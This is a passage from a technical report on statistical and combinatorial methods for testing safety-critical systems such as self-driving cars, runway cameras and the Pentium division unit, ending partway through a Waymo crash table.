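Suppose glare off a wet runway occurs in one approach out of 10,000, and the camera fails in 1% of those approaches and in no others. It then fails in one approach out of a million. A tester sets the simulator to produce glare in half of all runs, so each run with glare has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have glare and about 50 of these fail. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, which is one in a million. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate takes about 20,000 runs, compared with 100 million if glare occurs at its natural rate.

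The runs without glare have a weight of about 2. If the camera unexpectedly failed in one of them, that failure would add 2/10,000 to the estimate, making it about 200 times as large. The estimate is therefore stable only if the tester already knows roughly where the failures are.

The ideal *q* would produce only failing runs, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that testers cannot construct this distribution in practice because it depends on the probability they want to estimate.

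The weights also become harder to control as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a run depends on 92 independent, normally distributed values, and the tester shifts each of them by half a standard deviation. The weight of a run is the product of 92 factors. Its average is 1, but the average of its square is e<sup>23</sup>, or about ten billion, so a few runs can dominate the result. If the tester shifts only four of the values, the average of the square is about 2.7.

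### Approaching failure in stages

*Subset simulation*, also called multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the camera's position error. The tester simulates 1,000 random approaches and keeps the 100 with the largest errors. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce new approaches, and discards any whose error is below the smallest among the original 100. The tester also rejects some changes at random to keep the conditions in their natural proportions. Once there are 1,000 approaches again, the tester keeps the worst 100 and repeats.

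Each round reaches an event with a probability of one in ten, given the previous round, so six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. If the runs in each round were independent, these 6,000 or so runs would give a standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match that. In practice, the new approaches resemble the ones they came from, which makes the error larger. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) knew of no proof that the method remains efficient when this resemblance is taken into account.

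Subset simulation also relies on error rising as conditions get closer to causing a failure. Suppose the camera's error grows steadily as fog thickens, but glare makes it lose the runway with no earlier rise in error. The first rounds then keep the foggy approaches and discard those with almost enough glare to cause a failure.

The *cross-entropy method* works in similar stages. After each round, it fits a simple distribution, often a normal one, to the worst runs and draws the next round from it. A single normal distribution can fit one cluster of failures well, but it fits two distant clusters poorly.

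### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each step of a simulation, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a movement by another vehicle. It is rewarded if the system fails and penalized for improbable disturbances, so it learns to produce plausible failures. For example, with normally distributed sensor errors, three errors of two standard deviations have a probability density about seven times that of a single error of four. If both sequences cause a crash, the first earns a higher reward. The method's developers first applied it to ACAS X.

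Engineers can study the failures that a simulation search finds and repair the system. However, the search does not estimate the probability of failure, and it may find no failures because the search was poor.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They simulated a self-driving car in traffic based on recorded human driving. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding vehicle had 33 options: change lanes left, change lanes right, or choose one of 31 accelerations. Eight such vehicles have about 1.4 trillion joint choices at every step.

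To keep the weights under control, they changed as little as possible. A neural network set the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle would make a hostile manoeuvre, and all other vehicles drove normally. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible. In their basic experiment, this removed 99.78% of the time steps from the training data.

That experiment covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. Plain simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the trained traffic needed about 91,000, a 2,100-fold reduction. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common per test as in normal traffic, but the unequal weights cancelled about nine tenths of this advantage. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was 940-fold. The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. The car needed 156 tests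 on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in normal traffic.

In one version of the training, Feng and colleagues collected data using the same traffic behaviour they were training. The traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress, but the finished test environment underestimated the car's crash rate. They could detect the error because they had run 234 million plain simulations for comparison. Developers who use the method to avoid those runs would not have that comparison.

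### Learned generators of failures

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sensor errors that cause crashes. In their simulation, a self-driving car crosses an intersection while another car approaches. The self-driving car observes the other car 23 times, and each observation has two errors in position and two in speed, so the model generates 92 values per run.

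It starts with random errors. In each training round, a simulator measures how close the two cars came, and the model trains on the closest tenth of the runs. The researchers trained a separate model for each road from which the other car could arrive. They then compared the generated failures with those from three weeks of plain simulation on a computer cluster:

| Road | Plain runs | Failures in plain runs | Failure rate of generated runs | Increase in failures per run | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
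|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 21% | 147,000 times | 80% | no failures found |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.48% | 6 times | 90% | 48% |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.94% | 430 times | 43% | 24% |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 1.6% | 170 times | 78% | 38% |

The increase in failures per run does not account for training time, which was between 16 and 90 hours per model. Coverage here means roughly the share of known failures that have a generated failure close by, which differs from its meaning in the rest of the report. For the west road, more than half of the known failures had no generated failure close by. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that coverage is high in all four scenarios.

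These percentages include only failures that plain simulation had already found. Even 707 million runs have a 49% chance of missing a failure region that each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting. If the diffusion model missed it too, the coverage figure would not change.

### Searching for different kinds of failure

A search can also favour variety. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which engineers can run a simulator often but can run the real system, or a more realistic simulator, only a few times. Their method uses results from the first simulator to predict which scenarios will cause failures in the second system. It also favours scenarios far from those already tested.

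They applied it to a walking robot with three parameters, a robot arm with 19, and a driving program with 384. The 384 parameters are numbers that together encode a recorded traffic situation, so they do not correspond to 384 separate physical conditions. The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing methods. This gain is small compared with those in the previous two studies, partly because failures were common. In the driving task, more than a fifth of randomly chosen tests failed.

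In another task, the system had to detect vehicles in road images. With the full method, 24% of the tests revealed failures and 3% revealed severe ones. When the researchers removed the two parts that encourage variety, the share of failures rose to 32%, but the share of severe failures fell to 1%. The average distance between failures, which they used to measure coverage, fell from 0.78 to 0.48. A developer who only counted failures would therefore have chosen the search that found less varied ones.

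A large average distance shows that the known failures differ from each other. It does not show how many other kinds remain.

### A precise estimate that is six times too low

Arief and colleagues prove that importance sampling can give a wrong answer that looks reliable when it misses a failure region. The following example applies their theorem to the runway camera.

Suppose failures depend only on the crosswind, which is normally distributed. The camera fails if the wind from the left is at least 4 standard deviations above average, or if the wind from the right is at least 3.6. Failures from left winds have a probability of 32 in a million and those from right winds 159 in a million, so the true failure probability is 191 in a million.

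A search finds the left-hand region first. The tester centres the sampling distribution on that region's edge and makes 10,000 runs, of which about half fail. After reweighting, the estimated failure probability is about 32 in a million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 33. The true value is six times as high, although the narrow interval makes the estimate look precise. The chance that any of the 10,000 runs reaches the right-hand region is about one in seven billion.

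The method is still mathematically unbiased, because the average over infinitely many repetitions would be correct. About one repetition in seven billion would include a right-hand failure, whose weight of at least five billion would push the estimated probability above 500,000. All the others would give a wrong value near 32 in a million, and more runs would only narrow the interval around it.

An engineer varying only the wind would think to check it from both sides, but when twenty parameters can each be unusually high or low, there are more than a million combinations to check.

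### Protection against missed regions

A common safeguard is to draw some plain runs, say one in ten, from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed 10, so an unexpected failure no longer produces an absurd estimate. But the 1,000 plain runs have only a 15% chance of hitting the right-hand region. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 19,000 plain runs, or 190,000 runs in total.

Almost all the evidence against a failure region that the search has not found comes from the plain runs, and the usual zero-failure bound applies to them. Ruling out an unknown region whose probability is one in a billion therefore still takes about three billion plain runs, however efficient the search is elsewhere.

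Arief and colleagues propose getting around this by assuming that if the system fails under some conditions, it also fails under more extreme ones. Passing a test then shows that all milder conditions are safe. Their method uses such tests to enclose the whole failure region in a larger set and estimates the probability of that set. The result may be much too high, but apart from sampling error it cannot be too low. Like the limit on how steeply a safety margin can fall, this assumption lets a single run determine the outcome at infinitely many points.

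Real systems may not satisfy this assumption. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined whether eight openly available driving programs that passed a difficult scenario also passed easier versions of it. Most were inconsistent, and a program could handle a difficult situation but fail in one with fewer vehicles or more space between them. For such programs, an upper bound that relies on the assumption could be too low. The finding also undermines the common practice of testing only the worst cases.

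### When to stop testing

Many developers work from a catalogue of scenario types, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and simulate several versions of each. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) ask when this testing can stop. Covering the whole catalogue is not a satisfactory stopping point, because the boundaries between types are partly arbitrary and the remaining risk of a crash is still unknown after the vehicle has passed every type.

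They propose measuring the probability of failure per randomly chosen scenario. To calculate it, they multiply each scenario type's failure probability by its share of real driving, then add the results. Testing can stop when the total, including its uncertainty, falls below the risk assessors will accept. The developer cannot get the shares of real driving from the catalogue alone, so an operational profile is also needed.

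The operational profile also determines which test plan finds a fault sooner. Suppose there are 100 scenario types, a budget of 1,000 tests, and a single fault that causes failure in 10% of the scenarios of one type. Running ten tests of each type has a 35% chance of missing the fault. Drawing all 1,000 scenarios from the operational profile has a 90% chance of missing it if that type makes up 0.1% of driving, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance if it makes up 10%. Zhao and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that neither approach is always better.

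### Errors in the simulator

All these methods estimate how a system behaves in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real-world estimate into the sampling error of the simulated tests, the sampling error of the real tests, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulated tests reduces only the first of these.

Their example uses invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The comparison passes only after engineers improve the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios.

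The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval is for the near-miss rate in the simulator. Based on the 500 road scenarios alone, the real rate is between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and the comparison of simulator and road results allowed a difference of two percentage points.

The check is weaker for rare events. If crashes occur in one scenario in a million, a sample of 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator in which the car can never crash would match that result. Two estimates can also agree even when they come from completely different failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the simulator's physics and development. They point out that a hazard missing from the simulator is far worse than a simulated failure that would never happen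 on a road.

Feng and colleagues, for example, varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not the weather, so their crash rates cannot reveal a camera that fails in low sun, even though the method reached its chosen precision. Research on testing also relies heavily on simulators. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that 23 used simulation alone.

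Parashar and colleagues measured how much a substitute that takes less computation can reveal about the system of interest. In the driving task, they compared a replay of recorded traffic with a fuller simulation, in which the driving program's actions affected what happened next. In the regions with failures, the replay results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the fuller simulation's predicted results, so the replay helped little.

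ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506 on 7 October, setting out international criteria and procedures for assessing the virtual environments in which companies test automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the assessment covers how the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the results to support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible.

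The document does not cover the assessment of individual models within a simulator, such as a sensor model, or the performance of the driving system itself. A company could therefore have a fully qualified simulator and still run too few scenarios in it, or the wrong ones.

### Ten billion simulated miles

In an interview with Xiao Yisi (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, criticized the use of simulated mileage as evidence of safety. He said the American industry's claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident mean nothing unless the company relates the figure to real driving and states the weather, the road conditions and the vehicle's configuration. More fundamentally, he objected that nobody has a coverage criterion for self-driving cars, and that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi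 safe. Sifakis advises the Chinese ride-hailing company Caocao, which plans to operate 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that simulated mileage gives some indication of exposure but has little value as safety evidence on its own. He wants criteria that make it highly probable that the tests cover the hazardous situations that matter, including severe ones that rarely occur in ordinary traffic.

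His objection defeats any claim of complete coverage. It is also a strong objection to the claim that accidents are rare, unless the simulated miles were independent, followed the operational profile and used one fixed version of the software. Under those conditions, ten billion miles without an accident would support a rate below three accidents per ten billion miles. The dispute is over whether the miles meet these conditions, which cannot be determined from the total alone.

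A perfect record over ten billion simulated miles should raise doubts about the simulator. Feng and colleagues give the crash rate of average American drivers as 1.9 per million miles, which would mean about 19,000 crashes over that distance. Other road users cause some crashes that no driving system could prevent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from Mobileye, gives the example of a car that is surrounded by others and can do nothing to guarantee its own safety. If a simulated car never crashes, the other road users in the simulation may be too well behaved, or the developer may be counting only the crashes that its own car caused.

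Developers argue that they have no practical alternative to simulation. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) calls validation infeasible without more simulation, because a test fleet could need centuries to drive the required distance. Dangerous situations also arise only by chance in road tests, and deliberately creating them in real traffic would put people at risk. In a simulator, engineers can repeat a near collision thousands of times with small changes. Li, Sifakis and colleagues agree that ordinary road tests do not effectively cover rare incidents and that simulation gives testers the most control.

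Simulation is useful for finding faults. Once engineers reproduce a simulated crash on a test track, they know the fault is real, regardless of how much of the parameter space the search covered. But when the search stops finding crashes, they need a coverage criterion to decide whether any remain.

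## Failure reports: how many variables it takes to cause a failure

A runway camera may have twenty operating parameters, but a fault in it may depend on only two, such as sun height and rainfall. If every fault depended on just a few parameters, a tester could cover the combinations of values within each small group of parameters instead of every combination of all twenty. Samples alone cannot show that a system's faults are limited in this way, but a long history of failures in similar systems might make it plausible. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have collected much of that history.

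### Counting the conditions

For each recorded failure, the NIST researchers counted how many conditions had to hold at the same time. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example of a failure that needed two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn began with 15 years of medical device recalls from the US Food and Drug Administration. Of these, 342 involved software-controlled devices, but only 109 of those records had enough information to count the conditions that caused the failure. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) covers 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) adds 329 error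 reports from the development of a large scientific database at NASA.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide, set these results beside two further data sets. One covers network security software. The other covers an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted the faults themselves. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions:

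| Software | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

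NIST's *Our Research Program* now puts the maximum number of conditions needed to cause a failure at six, based on thousands of failure reports. NIST calls this pattern the "interaction rule".

Below that maximum, the number of variables it takes to cause a failure varies widely by kind of software. Tests of all pairs of values would have caught 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of those in network security software. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe carried a program that planned the probe's operations. Pairwise tests found more than 80% of the bugs that kept this planner from finding a correct plan, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

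The rule may hold because few decisions in programs depend on many variables at once. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues reports that 94% of 7,685 branching statements in the software of five airborne systems depended on one or two variables. But 19 of the statements depended on more than six variables, including one that depended on 19.

### Covering arrays

To make use of the rule, a tester needs a set of tests that contains all the small combinations. A *covering array* of strength *t* is a test set in which every combination of values of any *t* parameters appears at least once. Four tests are enough for strength two on three switches:

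| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. The full set has eight tests, so the saving here is small, but it grows quickly with the number of switches because each test covers many groups at once. With ten switches, a single test sets 120 groups of three. Thirteen tests can cover every setting of every group of three, compared with 1,024 tests for all combinations. With 34 switches, 33 tests are enough, compared with 17 billion.

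For *n* parameters with *v* values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to *v*<sup>*t*</sup> × log *n*, where *t* is the strength. Adding parameters therefore increases the number of tests only slightly, while raising the strength by one multiplies it by about *v*.

Kuhn and Reilly use the example of a device with 20 inputs and ten values for each, which has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. There are 190 ways to choose two of the inputs, and each pair of inputs has 100 combinations of values, which makes 19,000 value pairs. Each test contains 190 of these, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. A tool available at the time needed 180. The same calculation works for larger groups:

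| Strength | Groups of inputs | Value combinations | Minimum number of tests | Random runs for a 95% chance of covering all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 19,000 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1.14 million | 1,000 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 48 million | 10,000 | 207,000 |
| 6 | 38,760 | 39 billion | 1 million | 27 million |
| 20 | 1 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Real arrays are larger than the minimum because some combinations appear more than once. In their NASA study, Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 tests for strength four and give two to three times the minimum as a rule of thumb. By that rule, strength six requires two to three million tests, which would take less than an hour at 1,000 runs per second, compared with three billion years for the full grid.

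If the tester draws every value with equal probability, as the last column assumes, random runs can also achieve this coverage. They take about eight hours for strength six, and a computer can check afterwards whether any group is missing. Runs drawn from the operational profile take far longer.

### What an array leaves untested

In a complete array of strength six, every combination of the chosen values of any six parameters occurs in at least one run. If a fault causes a failure whenever six particular parameters take certain chosen values, regardless of the other fourteen parameters' values, at least one run must fail.

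Tests can miss a fault that occurs only when seven parameters take particular values. Any seven parameters have ten million value combinations, and a million tests can include at most a tenth of them. Those tests also cover at most one in 100 trillion of the combinations of all the device's parameters. A report of 100% coverage therefore means little without the strength, which is the number of parameters in each combination counted.

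The guarantee also covers only the chosen values, so an array of any strength can miss a failure region that lies between them. Kuhn and colleagues suggest dividing continuous ranges into classes of values that the system should treat alike. They call the result "pseudoexhaustive" because it depends on the tester drawing the classes correctly. Making the classes finer by halving every interval multiplies the minimum number of tests for a strength-six array by 64, compared with about a million for a full grid of twenty parameters.

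An ordinary covering array does not control the order of events. NASA's Mars Pathfinder failed after a complicated series of events blocked its critical processes, and no single combination of settings describes such a series. Kuhn and Reilly therefore did not expect covering arrays to work for most real-time software whose testing depends on event sequences, although they may suit parts of such systems. The same limitation applies to a runway camera that combines successive images.

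Finally, nobody can inspect two million results by hand, so the tester needs an automatic check, and a faulty check can pass a run that should fail. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls combinatorial testing "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that it does not guarantee finding all defects.

The tests in a covering array do not follow the operational profile, so their pass rate does not estimate reliability. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with test sets of strength two, three and four, built from categories such as "person", "vehicle" and "outdoor". The test sets resembled the training data less as their strength increased.

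### Which failures get into the records

The case for stopping at strength six depends on there being no failure in the records that needed more than six conditions. If the 803 reports on medical devices, the browser, the server and the NASA database were a random sample of all faults in such software, the zero-failure bound would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.4% of faults need more than six conditions.

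But the reports are a biased sample of faults, because a fault has to cause a failure before anyone can report it. Suppose every parameter has ten equally likely values. A fault that needs two particular values causes a failure once in 100 uses, and one that needs six causes a failure once in a million. One that needs ten causes a failure once in ten billion, so after a million uses there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone has seen it. The records would look almost the same whether or not the software contained such faults.

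A fault that requires several conditions at once can be dismissed as rare only if those conditions are independent. Darkness, cold, snow, worn tyres and a dirty camera tend to occur together in winter, so a failure that needs all five may be fairly common in a place where nobody has tested the system.

The way the researchers selected reports may also have favoured simple failures. They could not classify 233 of the 342 medical device recalls, and a failure with many interacting causes is probably harder to describe fully. If all the unclassified recalls needed three or more conditions, the share that pairwise tests would catch would fall from 97% to 31%. The true figure is probably much closer to 97%, but the records are not enough to determine it. The browser sample contained only bugs that programmers had already fixed, so it left out any that nobody could reproduce.

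Kuhn and Reilly point out that the count of conditions behind a failure can be too high, because some server reports list every configuration setting even though only one or two may have mattered. The count can also be too low, because some browser reports name a single function that sets several conditions. Kuhn and Reilly also did not know how thoroughly anyone had tested the software, so the reports may mainly contain the bugs that were easiest to find.

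In their guide, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the remaining faults take more variables to trigger. The low figures for network security software, which was already in use, fit this explanation. But the medical devices were also in use, and they had the highest share of failures caused by one or two conditions. Kuhn and colleagues describe the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

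Even so, covering combinations is a good way to choose tests for ordinary software. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers predicts how well it detects faults. A tester can use this measure to choose between two suites, but it does not show what the better one missed.

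### Driving scenarios

Driving systems have continuous parameters and react to events as they happen, so the software records are a weak guide to them. *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing* (Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for crashes with two automatic emergency braking systems. The researchers observed that at least four parameters had to interact to produce critical scenarios with high probability.

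*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) later tested covering arrays on two prototypes of such a system in simulation. Arrays of strength three found every type of fault on the researchers' list, but random testing and a guided search did not do so in every experiment. This is compatible with the earlier result because an array of strength three also contains many combinations of four values by chance, and finding one example of each fault type is easier than finding every dangerous combination. The highest strength a driving system needs is still unknown, according to the paper.

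An array cannot make up for a parameter list that is too short. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares simulations of full driving scenarios with simplified versions described by a few numbers. With three or five parameters, the simplified versions missed many of the failures, and one missed almost all the failures of two of the driver models. Small changes in how another car accelerates or brakes can decide whether there is a crash, and a short list of numbers smooths out these changes.

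Developers often combine arrays with sampling. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), they use an array to select combinations of intervals and then draw specific values from those intervals. This tests more than one fixed value per interval, but gaps between the sampled points remain. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated drives is adequate, measures coverage of single categories and pairs, but not larger combinations. It merges both into one weighted score, so a set can score well even if some pairs are missing.

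### Learned systems

A neural network usually adds up many inputs at every node, so the explanation that programs branch on few variables does not apply to it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several methods that apply combinatorial coverage to networks anyway. Some cover combinations of active neurons, and others cover combinations of labels or of features that a second network learned from the training data. None of these targets corresponds directly to the conditions in an ODD.

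The most favourable evidence concerns average accuracy. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) altered images and sentences in several ways at once, for example by changing a picture's brightness, zoom and blur. Three alterations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations. They tested the 91 combinations with at most two alterations and trained a statistical model on the results to predict the other 125. Across five tasks, including some with four alterations, the error in the predicted average accuracy was below 7%.

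This saving is useful to a developer who wants to know how accuracy declines in bad conditions, but it does not help much in ruling out failures. On a set of 10,000 images, an error of five percentage points amounts to 500 images, and all 500 could be images that the network gets wrong only when three alterations coincide.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, looked at individual cases and ran every combination in a small test space. They put 1,500 questions about photographs to four openly available models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. They altered each photograph in 20 ways, using five types of change such as blur at four levels each, and did the same with the wording of each question, for example by adding typing errors. This gives 40 tests with one alteration and 400 with both. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single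 tests:

| Model | Questions | Share that failed at least one of the 400 joint tests | Share of all joint tests failed | Failing questions found by 25 pairwise tests | Found by 25 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.0% | 51% | 46% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 0.3% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.5% | 53% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.4% | 57% | 44% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when look-alike characters replaced some letters in the question. With both changes, it answered "Brown". When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred, so random variation does not explain most of them. Grading errors explain some failures, since a manual review of 71 clearly upheld only 57.

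The pairwise tests were covering arrays of strength two on four parameters: the type of image change, its level, the type of text change and its level. They did better than random tests but still missed almost half of the questions that could fail. Starting with the strongest alterations worked better, finding 61% to 68% of those questions in 25 tests. However, passing the severe tests did not guarantee passing milder ones. Of the questions for which the Qwen models also passed all 25 tests at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed in a milder test, partly because the typing errors fell in different places at each level.

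The result also shows a weakness in the interaction rule, which is that the number of conditions behind a failure depends on how the tester divides up the parameters. With four parameters, a failure that occurs only at particular types and levels needs four conditions. If the tester instead treats the altered photograph as one parameter with 20 values and the altered question as another, the same failure needs only two conditions, but an array of strength two then contains all 400 tests. A limit of six conditions therefore has no fixed meaning until the parameters are chosen.

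Past failures were a better guide than the arrays. For each model, Wan and Wang ordered the tests by how often the other three models had failed them. The first 25 tests found 66% of the vulnerable questions for BLIP-2 and 79% to 80% for the other models.

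## Records of deployed systems: failures that testing missed

Testers can learn from a failure only after it happens, and many failures happen in products that have already passed their tests. Everyday use exposes a system to far more conditions than testing does, including some that nobody thought to list.

### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely was working with reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), he noticed that his computer sometimes divided incorrectly. The fault was in its processor, Intel's new Pentium.

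The Pentium divides much as people do on paper, one digit of the quotient at a time. At each step it uses the leading bits of the divisor and remainder to look up the next digit in a table. The chip uses about half of the table's 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held a 2 were empty, and the chip read them as 0. Intel blamed an error in a script, but the later analysis of the circuit in *Intel's $475 million error* traces the fault to a mathematical mistake that left out 16 entries, 11 of which have no effect.

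Nobody could have tried every division. Even ignoring signs and exponents, there are 2<sup>104</sup> different pairs of 64-bit numbers, and testing them all at 100 million divisions per second would take about six million billion years. Microprocessor Report (1994) gives Intel's estimate that the chip divides 1.14 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of all pairs incorrectly, or about one in nine billion. At that rate, a billion random divisions would have an 89% chance of missing the flaw, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 26 billion divisions.

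Intel calculated that the Pentium bug would give an average user a wrong result once in 27,000 years. That estimate corresponds to about 900 random divisions a day, but the numbers people divide are not random. Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reported that the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found error rates ranging from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications. The same chip could therefore be about ten million times less reliable under one operational profile than under another.

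The reason is that the vulnerable divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or just below a power of two times one of these numbers. Random numbers rarely fall there, but a calculation that should give exactly 3 often gives 2.9999999 because of rounding. The engineer Tim Coe (1994), who built a software model of the faulty circuit, found an especially bad case. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should return the original number, but the Pentium returns 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. Coe's posted formula multiplies by 4,195,835 instead, but this is evidently a slip, because the answer he gives is the Pentium's result for the correct calculation.

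Large test suites could miss the flaw as well. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), by the makers of the mathematical software Mathematica, says that their "huge battery of tests" never ran into the flaw naturally and that no user had reported meeting it in actual work. Intel found the flaw itself, but only after the chip was on sale. *Intel*, an article on the company's history, quotes a November 1994 news report in which the company said it had discovered the flaw in the middle of the year and corrected it in newer chips. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty Pentium, which cost it $475 million.

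Testers would have had a manageable number of targets, at most 2,048, if they had measured coverage by table entries instead of pairs of numbers. But they would have needed to examine the chip's internal design to work out which divisions lead to each entry. A division reaches the empty entries only after several steps, so the first 11 bits after the binary point are always correct.

A proof can use the same structure. It has to show that if the remainder is within a certain range before a step, the digit from the table keeps it in that range afterwards. If this holds for every usable entry, it holds at every step of every division. After the Pentium flaw, chip makers turned to such proofs for their arithmetic units. J Strother Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a computer to prove that the division program of AMD's K5 processor rounds its results correctly. In 2009, Roope Kaivola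 and colleagues at Intel reported using formal verification as the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions. The work took about twenty person-years, and they dropped coverage-driven testing of that part entirely.

### How many miles a comparison takes

Engineers cannot list every road condition and check each one, so the evidence that driverless cars are safe comes largely from driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving is needed. In 2013, Americans drove nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that.

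A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for this. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take far longer. If their true fatality rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not practically establish safety by test-driving cars before selling them.

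Passenger services have since driven the first of these distances. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At its pace over the previous six months, about 3.5 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July.

Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people do not report. The crash counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

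| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
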